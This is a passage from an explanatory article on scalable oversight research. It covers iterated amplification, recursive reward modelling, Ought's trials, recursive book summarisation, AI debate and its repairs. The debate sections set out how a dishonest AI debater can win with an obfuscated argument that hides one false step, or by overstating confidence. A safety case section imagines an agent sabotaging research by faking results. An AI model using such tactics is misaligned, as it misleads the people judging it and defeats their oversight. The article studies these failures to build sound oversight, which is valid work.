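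Irving and colleagues planned to save human time as RLHF does, by training a model to predict the judge's verdicts. They expected this model to need less ability than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The model would reduce the number of debates people had to read, but the debaters would still have to write every one.

The 2018 version needs no debates after training. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, Bob still checks each of Alice's answers after training and objects if he finds a flaw, but no human judges the exchange.

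The 2018 paper also considers whether debate would make models less capable, since part of what a model learns would be how to argue instead of how to answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that looking for counterarguments would improve a model's thinking enough to make up for this. They were less sure that debate could compete with training that needed no people. A simulated environment can produce practice examples much faster than human judges can, even if what it rewards has little to do with what people want.

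## How does iterated amplification work, and what happened when it was tried?

In each round of iterated amplification, a person splits up hard questions for copies of a model to help with, and the model then learns to give the resulting answers directly. Call the person H and the model M. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for the two working together, and Amp(H, M) is the same thing with the person spelled out. Each round replaces the model with a new one that imitates the pair:

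$$M_{n+1} = \text{Distil}\big(\text{Amp}(H, M_n)\big)$$

Distillation here means ordinary supervised learning. The developer draws questions Q from some collection D and records the answer $A_n(Q)$ that Amp(H, Mₙ) gives to each. Training then adjusts the new model's parameters θ to make those answers as probable as possible:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Q \sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(A_n(Q) \mid Q)\big]$$

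The formula contains no correct answers, so the only standard is what the assisted person said. D must also include the subquestions that come up along the way, because M gives poor help on questions unlike any it was trained on.

### One question through two rounds

One problem in the 2018 paper shows how the loop works. Suppose each of eight numbered squares has an arrow to another: 1→5, 5→2, 2→8, 8→3, 3→7, 7→1, 4→6 and 6→4. The task is to find where a counter on square 1 ends up after four moves. H can look up single arrows. For anything longer, H halves the number of moves and asks about each half.

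In the first round, M is untrained. When H asks it where a counter on square 1 lands after two moves, it returns a random square, so H's answer to the four-move question is useless. But H can answer any two-move question without M by looking up two arrows, and M trains on those answers.

In the second round, H asks the same thing and M correctly answers 2. H then asks where a counter on 2 lands after two moves, and M answers 3. So H answers 3, which is right (1→5→2→8→3). M trains on H's answers until it can answer four-move questions directly, and in the next round H can use it for eight-move questions. An odd number of moves takes one extra look-up. Each round doubles the number of moves M can handle, so five rounds cover everything up to 63 moves, the most the paper tried.

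In the actual experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran the answering and the training at the same time rather than in separate rounds, so the targets M was trained on kept improving. To save H's time, they also trained a second model to predict how H would split questions and combine answers, and used it to produce M's training data. This model's task is easier than M's because it never requires solving a whole problem.

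The loop closely resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go without studying human games. A network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses the network to explore many continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. This step corresponds to amplification. The network then learns to predict the search's choice, which corresponds to distillation and makes the next search stronger.

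But AlphaGo Zero also learns from who won the game. If the network and the search share a flaw, it will eventually lead to lost games, and training on those results will correct it. Amplification has no final score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the replies. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the paper, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, describes AlphaGo Zero's method as reinforcing an existing training signal and amplification as building one up from scratch. Because amplification doesn't need an existing signal, it might work on tasks that nobody can score, but most of the worries about it also come from the lack of that signal.

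### People consulting people

Suppose every round worked perfectly. M would then answer as H would with the help of the previous M, which answers as H would with the help of the one before, and so on down. Unrolled, this is a tree of people who each consult more people. Alignment researchers call the infinite version HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", and its definition refers to itself:

$$\text{HCH} = \text{Amp}(H, \text{HCH})$$

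Nobody could run such a team, because if each person asks five subquestions, a tree with ten levels below the top already needs about 12 million people. M is supposed to approximate the team's answers using only the compute needed to run one model.

Christiano and colleagues argued that a team of copies of a model would perform well, because human organisations often do much better than individuals, and copies should be easier to organise than people. The copies have no office politics and can work one after another on tasks that can't be done in parallel. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, because a single copy can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than it does alone.

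Their example was a choice between two designs for a transit system. H asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, then splits these into smaller questions about things such as routes, capacity and maintenance. Combining the answers requires value judgments, which M is supposed to learn along with the facts. They did not test this example, and they left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to later work.

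### Helping a person judge instead of answer

A month after the amplification paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out DeepMind's variant, recursive reward modelling. Its helpers assist a person in evaluating the answer rather than contribute to the answer themselves.

A person trains the first agent, A₁, by giving it feedback without help, much as in RLHF. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of A₂, A₂ helps judge A₃, and so on. Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the person far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the person can train a helper to do it in the same way.

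Leike and colleagues called this an instance of iterated amplification, with a learned reward in place of imitation. A model trained by imitation learns to produce what the assisted person would have produced, but a model trained on rewards might write a novel that the person and their assistants could not have written, as long as they can tell that it is good.

This approach depends heavily on accurate judging. If the person and the helpers overlook some aspect of the work, training can push that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggested training another helper to look for such omissions. They left open whether a helper's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next agent.

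### Five problems with known solutions

In the 2018 experiments, H was a program that its developers had written by hand. It knew how to split each of five problems.

| Problem | Question | How H splits it | Questions H handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k moves? | Ask about each half of the journey | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, defined from other variables? | Find the values of those variables | 6,000 |
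| Union find | What label belongs to x's group? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step and ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with a model trained on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations in the table, because learning to split these problems is much easier than learning to solve them.

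The experiments also measured how errors accumulate. M was always slightly less accurate than the pair it imitated. At each level of difficulty, the pair was slightly less accurate than M was one level below, because it needed several correct replies from M to get one answer right. Over the five levels of the moves problem, these losses stayed small enough for M to learn.

The researchers showed that a model can learn stably from a perfect split of a problem without ever seeing a correct answer to the full problem, which was not obvious beforehand. As they point out in the paper, the results don't show whether people can split up real tasks, because the experiments used problems for which a perfect split was already known.

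### Splitting questions among people

Ought, a nonprofit with Christiano on its board, tested the part that OpenAI had left out. It had no capable models, so people played the helpers as well as H. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions, nearly all on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each session had seven to ten participants, who usually had 90 seconds for each small task. Ought (2018) reported that questions one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the group finished only a few. Ought described the approach as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and thought that with more time the group would have finished more questions.

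In a looser version, people worked on programming puzzles as a relay, each spending ten minutes and leaving notes for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four puzzles. Some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone either, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from splitting the work.

By March 2019 Ought had switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers, much as recursive reward modelling does. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree of work, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In the new set-up, a judge had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about an album review. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question produced two new answers, one honest and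 one not, and another judge under the same limits had to choose between them.

The trees still grew too large to manage. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought tried to limit the trees' growth by having the experts agree to follow only the most interesting branch, but by October it had not shown that the method worked reliably.

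The next trial used much smaller trees. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review, made a true or false claim about it, and backed the claim with quotations and intermediate claims. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument, and the claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. Ought (2020) analysed 2,722 judgments on 49 of these trees.

| What the judges had to go on | Accuracy |
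|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% |
| The claim, intermediate claims and quotations | 69% |

These numbers overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and chose it separately for each row. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, yet they scored 55%, so some of the gain in the other rows may also come from fitting the rule to the data. Two other rules that Ought tried gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed so much that small changes in the rule changed the verdicts, and Ought could not tell whether the last two rows really differed.

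One mistake involved a false claim that no short quotation could refute. The claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", and only the review as a whole made it clear that they were immature adults. Judges who saw a single step also tended not to notice when crucial evidence was missing.

Evans (2020), one of the researchers, announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a reader, later commented on the post that the results did not seem very conclusive, and could find no further update. That assessment seems fair. Ought's trials suggest that splitting up a task is slow and works poorly when the evidence is spread thinly through a text. They are weaker evidence of what would happen with trained models as helpers, which would be faster and might follow instructions more consistently.

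### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI's most ambitious test came three years after the original paper. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, then the company's large language model, to summarise entire novels. Leike and Christiano managed the team.

A program first cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins these summaries, usually about ten at a time, into longer texts for the model to summarise again. This repeats until one summary is left. People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing between pairs of the model's, as in RLHF. Someone judging a higher-level summary read only the summaries it was made from, not the book. If they had read the book, each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much.

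Wu and colleagues described their method as iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. It also counts as recursive reward modelling, since the lower summaries help a person judge the higher ones. But they left out the final distillation, so no model learned to summarise a whole book directly. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, far less than a novel. Distillation would also have saved little computing, because most of it went into summarising the individual passages.

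The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse. They often read like a list of events.

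Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step because they accumulated errors from every level. Training at the higher levels should have helped, but it didn't. A model trained only on the opening part of each tree did about as well as one trained on all of it, and the last model trained on full trees was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suspected that each round of training changed the summaries the higher levels worked from, so the model kept receiving inputs it had not trained on.

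Other errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Splitting can also lose a clue in a mystery novel that looks unimportant until the end, or a resentment that builds up through details too small for any chapter summary to mention. Ought's judges had a similar problem with film reviews.

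This is the best evidence that amplification can work on a real task, since people trained a model to do something they had no time to check in full. But summarising is unusually easy to split, because every step is the same kind of job and a program can divide the text. If errors pile up and context goes missing even here, these problems are likely to be worse for a task like writing a research plan, where it is unclear what the parts are. Current models can also read a whole novel at once, which removes the main reason for splitting this task.

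### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to amplification by asking why a system assembled from trustworthy helpers should itself be trustworthy. None of these trials addressed that objection, because they measured only whether the answers were good.

Yudkowsky thought amplification could end up like a large group of good people operating a computer by hand, each writing symbols on slips of paper according to instructions. If none of them understands the program, their goodness has no effect on what it does. In the version he discussed, each helper works for at most a day and sees only a small part of the problem. If people who learn algebra in a day are to jointly invent an advanced method for training neural networks, either one of them must understand the method, which takes longer than a day, or they must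 all carry out steps that none of them understands. In the second case, nobody could notice if the result were dangerous.

He also worried that the imitation would be imperfect. He accepted that an exact copy of a good person would be as safe as that person, and he valued the idea. But M is not an exact copy, and the next model imitates a group of such copies. Nobody knew how quickly the good qualities would be lost from one model to the next. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because the rules of Go determine who won.

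Ordinary mistakes can compound quickly. If each step in a tree is right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, a tree of 31 steps gives the right answer 73% of the time, and a tree of 1,000 steps almost never does. Giving every step to three helpers and taking a majority vote raises the larger tree's accuracy to 74%, but only if the helpers make their mistakes independently, which copies of one model probably don't. Voting also doesn't help against a flaw that every copy shares, which is the case Yudkowsky cared about most.

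Christiano replied that a system becomes dangerous when something inside it optimises for the wrong thing. He proposed starting with weak helpers that do not do this, combining them in ways that do not introduce the problem, and repeating the process. He had never argued that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He said imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place", but he distinguished being less clever than a person from working against one.

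He agreed that exact imitation was unrealistic. His approach depended instead on a stronger overseer being able to look inside a weaker model and see what it was doing, and on other techniques being able to stop a model from failing badly in rare situations. He called both hard problems, and said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that the approach was doomed.

This seems a good answer to the claim that amplification cannot work, but a weak reason to believe that it does. Christiano identified the extra assumption Yudkowsky had asked for but could not show that it holds. He suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then running the experiment. Later trials tested how well work can be divided, which was part of the disagreement, but not whether a group of harmless helpers could end up pursuing something harmful.

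The two men were closer to agreement on speed. Both thought that a safe method a million times slower than its unsafe rivals would be useless, and Christiano considered even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless. Distillation is supposed to prevent such slowdowns by training one fast model to do the work of a large team. OpenAI tested that step on toy problems in 2018 and skipped it in the book project.

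### Why Christiano moved on

By the time Filan interviewed him in December 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI and moved from writing code to working on theory. He doubted amplification mainly because he thought it could teach a model only what can be broken down, step by step, into pieces small enough for a person to do alone. He thought roughly the same limit applied to debate and recursive reward modelling.

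Some questions can't be broken into simpler ones. For example, no simpler subquestions lead to the height of the Eiffel Tower, so someone has to look it up. Ordinary training stores many such facts in a neural network. A team of people could in principle extract them by reading all the training data, but amplification relies on the model to do the subtasks, and the trained model may not be able to read that data and draw conclusions from it. A developer who relied on amplification alone could therefore end up with a model that has less knowledge than competing models.

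Christiano also came to think that a model's own abilities limit how large a tree of subquestions it can stand in for, much as they do for obfuscated arguments in debate. He had hoped that the tree could be arbitrarily large.

His first response was a method called imitative generalisation. The developer searches for a reference manual that lets people predict the data well, rather than adjusting a network to predict it. The manual might give the height of the Eiffel Tower, among many other facts. People then split up questions as before, but with the manual at hand.

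Christiano soon saw problems with this too. A network may contain a simulation of a billion numbers, and a manual that long would be very hard to search for and of little use to its readers. He also told Filan that "you're completely screwed" if the manual has to be text. A network that recognises images, for example, may encode the fact that a certain kind of curve usually belongs to a book, and explaining this in words takes far more room than storing it.

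He did not regard any of this as a refutation. When someone asked online whether amplification was still a live research direction, he called it a plausible but not yet fully worked-out way to train superhuman systems, and described imitative generalisation as a continuation of it. But he had begun to concentrate on cases that neither method could handle. He described one to Filan, in which a model represents the world in its own terms, perhaps as atoms rather than as people and cats. Someone who asks such a model for a future in which people are happy may get one in which they only look happy on camera.

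## Can a dishonest debater win with an argument nobody can refute?

In debates between people, a dishonest debater could often win with such an argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, with people as both debaters and judges. They reported in *Debate update* that a liar could frequently build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They called this the obfuscated argument problem. They had no fix for it and thought it might limit amplification as well as debate.

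### Physics questions and a run of loopholes

The debaters argued about physics problems involving, for example, a ball on a string or a train on a circular track. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge did not know which was which.

Workers from an online service judged the debates badly, partly because they paid too little attention, so the team screened them. It accepted people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The team wanted judges who made mistakes in physics because the judges stood in for people supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisors.

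Irving recalled in his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that Barnes worked in quick cycles, finding a flaw in the rules, fixing it and running more debates. These were the main changes:

| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| The liar avoids precise answers and steers away from weak points | Each side lists its claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| The liar's claims are all true but add up to a false impression | The debaters may also dispute which answer the claims support |
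| The liar uses a vague word and settles its meaning later | Cross-examination |
| The liar keeps returning to the same question | A debater pays a small part of their score to choose what comes next |
| The liar overstates a probability | The score punishes confident mistakes |

Cross-examination is possible because a developer can copy an AI system. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the developer saves a copy of that debater. Suppose Bob says that a train "feels no force", and later claims he meant no force in one particular direction. Alice can ask the saved copy what he meant. That copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't choose the meaning that would help Bob now. Bob has to decide what he means in advance or risk contradicting himself in front of the judge.

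Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team tried two substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could go back and change earlier moves, which worked only if people played in good faith. In the other, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the question. This gave debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes.

The scoring rule deals with a subtler way to cheat, which is to overstate confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the correct answer the higher probability, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead compared the logarithms of the two probabilities. Over 100 such claims, the liar gains about 0.02 points on each of the 98 that are true but loses about 5.3 on each of the two that are false, and ends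 up about 8.6 points behind.

In theory, cross-examination also made debate much more powerful. Debaters with unlimited computing power could now settle any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. That includes questions whose full justification is exponentially long, provided a person can understand each step. But the team then found obfuscated arguments, which none of the new rules stopped.

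### One bad step among a hundred

Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, all of which must be right for the conclusion to hold, and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. She can truthfully say only that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong.

Now suppose the argument is sound and the honest debater is defending it. The dishonest debater makes the same complaint to the judge that the honest one made before, that there is a mistake somewhere, that he can't find it, and that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong.

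The judge could check some steps at random. If the judge starts out thinking that both cases are equally likely, and k of the 100 steps turn out to be fine, the chance that the argument is sound is

$$P(\text{sound}) = \frac{1}{2 - k/100}$$

| Steps checked, all of them fine | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 100% |

The judge could check every step of a 100-step argument, but if the argument had a million steps, checking 10,000 and finding no errors would raise the judge's confidence only to 50.3%. The debate about prime numbers avoided this problem because Bob could count the primes and always knew which half to challenge.

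Random checks work much better if an argument's conclusion holds despite a few mistakes. If the conclusion fails only when at least 20 of the 100 steps are wrong, checking ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding an error in a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or fails only when many steps are wrong. They believed many important decisions rest on arguments that meet neither condition.

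### How to hide a flaw from yourself

A dishonest debater can make a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. To defend a false answer F, the debater picks a related claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these two claims is wrong, and which one depends on whether A is true.

The liar can go on splitting. To support any claim X, they choose another uncertain claim B and replace X with two claims:

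$$B \Rightarrow X \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$$

In logic, "B implies X" is false only when B is true and X is false. If X is true, both replacements, "B implies X" and "not B implies X", are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on B. When the original claim is false, each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

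In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's internal computations. That probably wouldn't help here. Alice might learn that Bob doesn't believe his answer, but not where the mistake is, because Bob doesn't know either.

Barnes and Christiano also give a simplified example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, though nobody has published its factors. A liar can argue that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that it has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is wrong, but to reliably say which, she would need to be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to succeed, because a judge might accept that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The judge would then give more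 weight to the liar's failure to find a mistake in the honest debater's proof than to the honest debater's failure to find one in the liar's argument.

In the physics debates, the honest arguments were just as unwieldy as the dishonest ones. The researchers wrote out parts of some honest arguments, and two reached about 30 claims before they were half finished. On the claims simple enough to put to the judge, the probabilities the two debaters gave differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

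A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument was of this suspicious kind. The team agreed this was the obvious next step but worried that the honest debater might not be able to explain her reasons. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but that feeling does not break down into steps a judge can check.

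It is still unclear how often the tactic works. The team published examples rather than success rates, and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. But as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. Irving and others had already pointed out that perfect play might take more computation than any real debater has. The experiments showed that people could exploit this limit in ordinary language, on questions that hadn't been chosen for that purpose.

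The result was also a serious setback for the theory. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, a judge can trust them only on problems in MA, the class where one side can write out a full argument short enough for a randomized checker to verify in polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano noted that a developer might then as well skip the complicated debate, have both debaters write out their entire arguments, and use a model trained to imitate a human checker to check them.

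### Why amplification has the same problem

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but it does have to split questions into smaller ones. When another reader asked how obfuscated arguments would affect amplification, the team replied that the equivalent problem is a split that includes questions the model can't answer.

Suppose a person asks whether a bridge design is safe and divides this into 100 smaller questions. The model answers 99 correctly, but its one mistake makes an unsafe bridge look safe. The combined answer looks just like one built from 100 correct replies. A person can't always tell whether it contains a mistake without working through the entire tree of questions, which amplification is meant to avoid. The next model then trains on the wrong answer.

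After the experiments, Barnes and Christiano no longer expected either method to verify arbitrarily large trees of reasoning. They thought the trees might have to be small compared with the computation used in training. If so, developers would have to trust the way a model learned from data for anything it knows beyond what such trees could cover.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the problem also applies to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model judges and revises answers according to a list of written principles. He thought there was "a pretty good shot" that such methods would hit the problem once models become too capable for people to supervise reliably.

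### Doubly-efficient debate: writing everything out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the first of the two main repairs in 2023. They called it doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. Its simplest form has three steps.

1. Alice gives her answer and writes out the complete argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob reads the whole argument and points to a step he thinks is wrong.
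3. The judge checks that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

In the example with 100 steps, Bob reads all of them and points to, say, step 63. He does roughly as much work as Alice, and the judge makes one judgment. If the argument is sound, Bob has no flawed step to point to.

The theorem covers any problem whose solution people could verify through long and careful examination, provided the examination's length grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. An honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for human judgments that vary at random, and checked the main theorem with the proof-checking software Lean.

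They give the example of training a model to draft contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but no developer could pay lawyers to read each draft in full. With this protocol, a human rater would see only a few sentences of each contract. The debaters would use what they had already learned about human judgment to predict how people would rate the rest.

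The theorem only applies if Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full. In software, this means explaining how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the later paper by the same researchers, calls this a significant sacrifice compared with debates that focus on one disputed point.

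Doubly-efficient debate deals with obfuscated arguments mainly by excluding questions on which nobody can write the whole argument down. Barnes and Christiano's experience with physics suggests that this excludes a lot. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more things than they can prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. Plenty of useful work remains, but the excluded questions include many of those that made debate attractive.

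### Prover-estimator debate: asking for probabilities

The second repair, from 2025, tries to bring back short debates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the two debaters different jobs.

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
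4. They repeat this on the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the older debates, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Here Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, so if neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

A simplified scoring rule shows how this changes the example with 100 steps. One step is wrong, nobody knows which, and Bob gives every step a 99% chance of being true. Suppose that when Alice says a probability is too low, she gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. If she does this for every step, she gains 0.01 on each of the 99 true steps and loses 0.99 on the false one, for a total of zero. She can't beat Bob on average unless she knows something about where the flaw is. If she does, Bob can learn it too without much more computation than she used.

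But suppose all 100 steps are true, and a dishonest Bob still gives each one 99%. Alice can correctly say that each number is too low, but she gains only 0.01 each time. Bob's small doubts are still enough to defeat an argument that needs every step. If the argument needed only 80 of the 100 steps, Bob would have to lower his probabilities to about 79% on average to make the conclusion certainly false. Alice would then gain about 0.21 on an average step, which would make his dishonesty easy to punish.

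The paper calls an argument stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims don't have a large effect on the main claim. It proves that an honest Alice can always win if she can split her claim into a stable set of claims she can answer. It also proves that an honest Bob, using about as much computing as a dishonest Alice, can beat her on average even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

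The researchers argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgments. That seems reasonable for a business plan or a medical diagnosis with several independent signs, but it is less reassuring for a mathematical proof or a computer program, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole thing. OpenAI's honest physics arguments would probably fail too, since an error in any one of their many claims could undermine them.

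Critics praised the mathematics but did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. Rejecting arguments that the protocol can't assess improves safety, but a developer still needs a way to reward correct answers that have no stable argument. If the correct answers to most hard questions have no stable argument, training would either push the model towards wrong answers or give it no useful signal. Nobody has shown how common stable arguments are. In an online discussion, Irving listed stability among the requirements, along with Alice knowing how to answer the claims she makes.

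The theorem also has little bearing on training, because its proof constructs a good Bob by repeatedly playing a fixed Alice against herself, whereas in training both debaters keep changing. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who joined later, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

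### What else debate would need

A solution to obfuscated arguments would still not be enough to make a system trained by debate safe. In their 2025 safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues imagined a company that uses an AI agent for its own AI research and wants to show that the agent won't sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. Their argument depends on four claims:

- training has made the agent good at debate;
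- an agent that is good at debate is mostly honest;
- the agent won't become much less honest once it is in use;
- the work can tolerate some errors.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the claim that good debaters are honest, because a dishonest agent might win with them. That claim also depends on judges whose mistakes debaters can't exploit. The claim about training depends on the agent not avoiding good strategies. The company would have to keep training the agent during use to keep it honest. Continued training can correct occasional lies in a long series of experiments, but it comes too late if a single lie could cause a disaster.

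The sketch treats most of these conditions as open research problems. It is useful mainly because it shows how much debate leaves to other methods. Even a lab convinced by the theory would have had to solve several further problems before relying on debate for safety.

Irving co-wrote both repairs and the safety case, yet in 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He also doubted that current experiments could show how serious it is. Models' accuracy falls after a few rounds of argument, whereas people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. In the same online discussion of the 2025 protocol, Irving said that experiments since the original finding had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped for more debates with people and for sets of questions designed to provoke the problem. Researchers have rarely reported obfuscated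 arguments in later experiments, but if Irving is right, this is only weak evidence that the problem is minor.

Irving does not regard the problem as hopeless, however. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment theory. They began by stating beliefs they expected each other to reject, and raised a hand to show how strongly they disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or any much like them, probably could not align superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed what Resolution could achieve, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

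Resolution's plan allows for either man to be right about particular methods. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hopes to find toy settings where researchers can prove that one training method works and another fails. He would also count clear evidence of an obstacle as a success, because it might persuade labs to change their methods or governments to coordinate a slowdown.

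## Does debate work in experiments?

In experiments since 2022, judges have usually done better after a debate than after hearing one adviser argue unopposed, but not reliably better than judges who answer alone. Nearly all of these experiments test whether a debate improves the judge's immediate verdict. Only a few use the verdicts to train a model, as the 2018 paper proposed, and the most substantial of those appeared in August 2026.

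### What debate has to beat

A debate experiment needs questions with known answers and a judge who can't reliably answer them. Researchers can withhold information from the judge, usually a long story that the debaters can read and quote from. Or they can give the judge all the information but choose a judge who is less capable than the debaters, such as a smaller model or a person who doesn't know the subject.

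When the story is hidden from the judge, a debater can win by finding the right quotation, so the experiment partly tests how well debate brings out evidence. Experiments with a less capable judge are closer to the real problem of scalable oversight.

The simplest test of debate is whether judges do better after a debate than they do alone. Researchers more often compare debate with consultancy, though, in which one consultant argues for an assigned answer and nobody opposes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. But in experiments, researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

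Whether the model chooses which answer to defend has a large effect on the baseline. Suppose a model gets 80% of two-choice questions right, and the judge believes whatever the model argues. If the model argues for its own answers, the judge also gets 80%. If a coin toss decides which answer it must defend, the judge gets 50%. Debate looks much better against the second number. Beating 50% shows that debate protects a judge from an adviser who is often wrong, which matters if models may deceive us, but it doesn't show that debate improves on ordinary feedback to a model that usually gives its best answer.

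Researchers have therefore added two other baselines.

| Comparison | What the judge gets |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question, with no help |
| Consultancy | One adviser, who defends an assigned answer |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, who defends the answer it prefers |
| Double consultancy | Two advisers, who never see each other's arguments |

Double consultancy is a demanding test because the judge hears about as much as in a debate, but no rebuttals. Double consultancy was the strongest baseline in the study that introduced it, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how human judges go wrong. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the usual debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols. They prefer to measure how much better an expert does by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge.

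### Hidden stories, 2022 to 2024

The first results came from two experiments that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, in which people argued over questions about long texts from a collection called QuALITY. In one experiment, each side made a single argument, while in the other, each side could also answer its opponent. Neither format made judges significantly more accurate.

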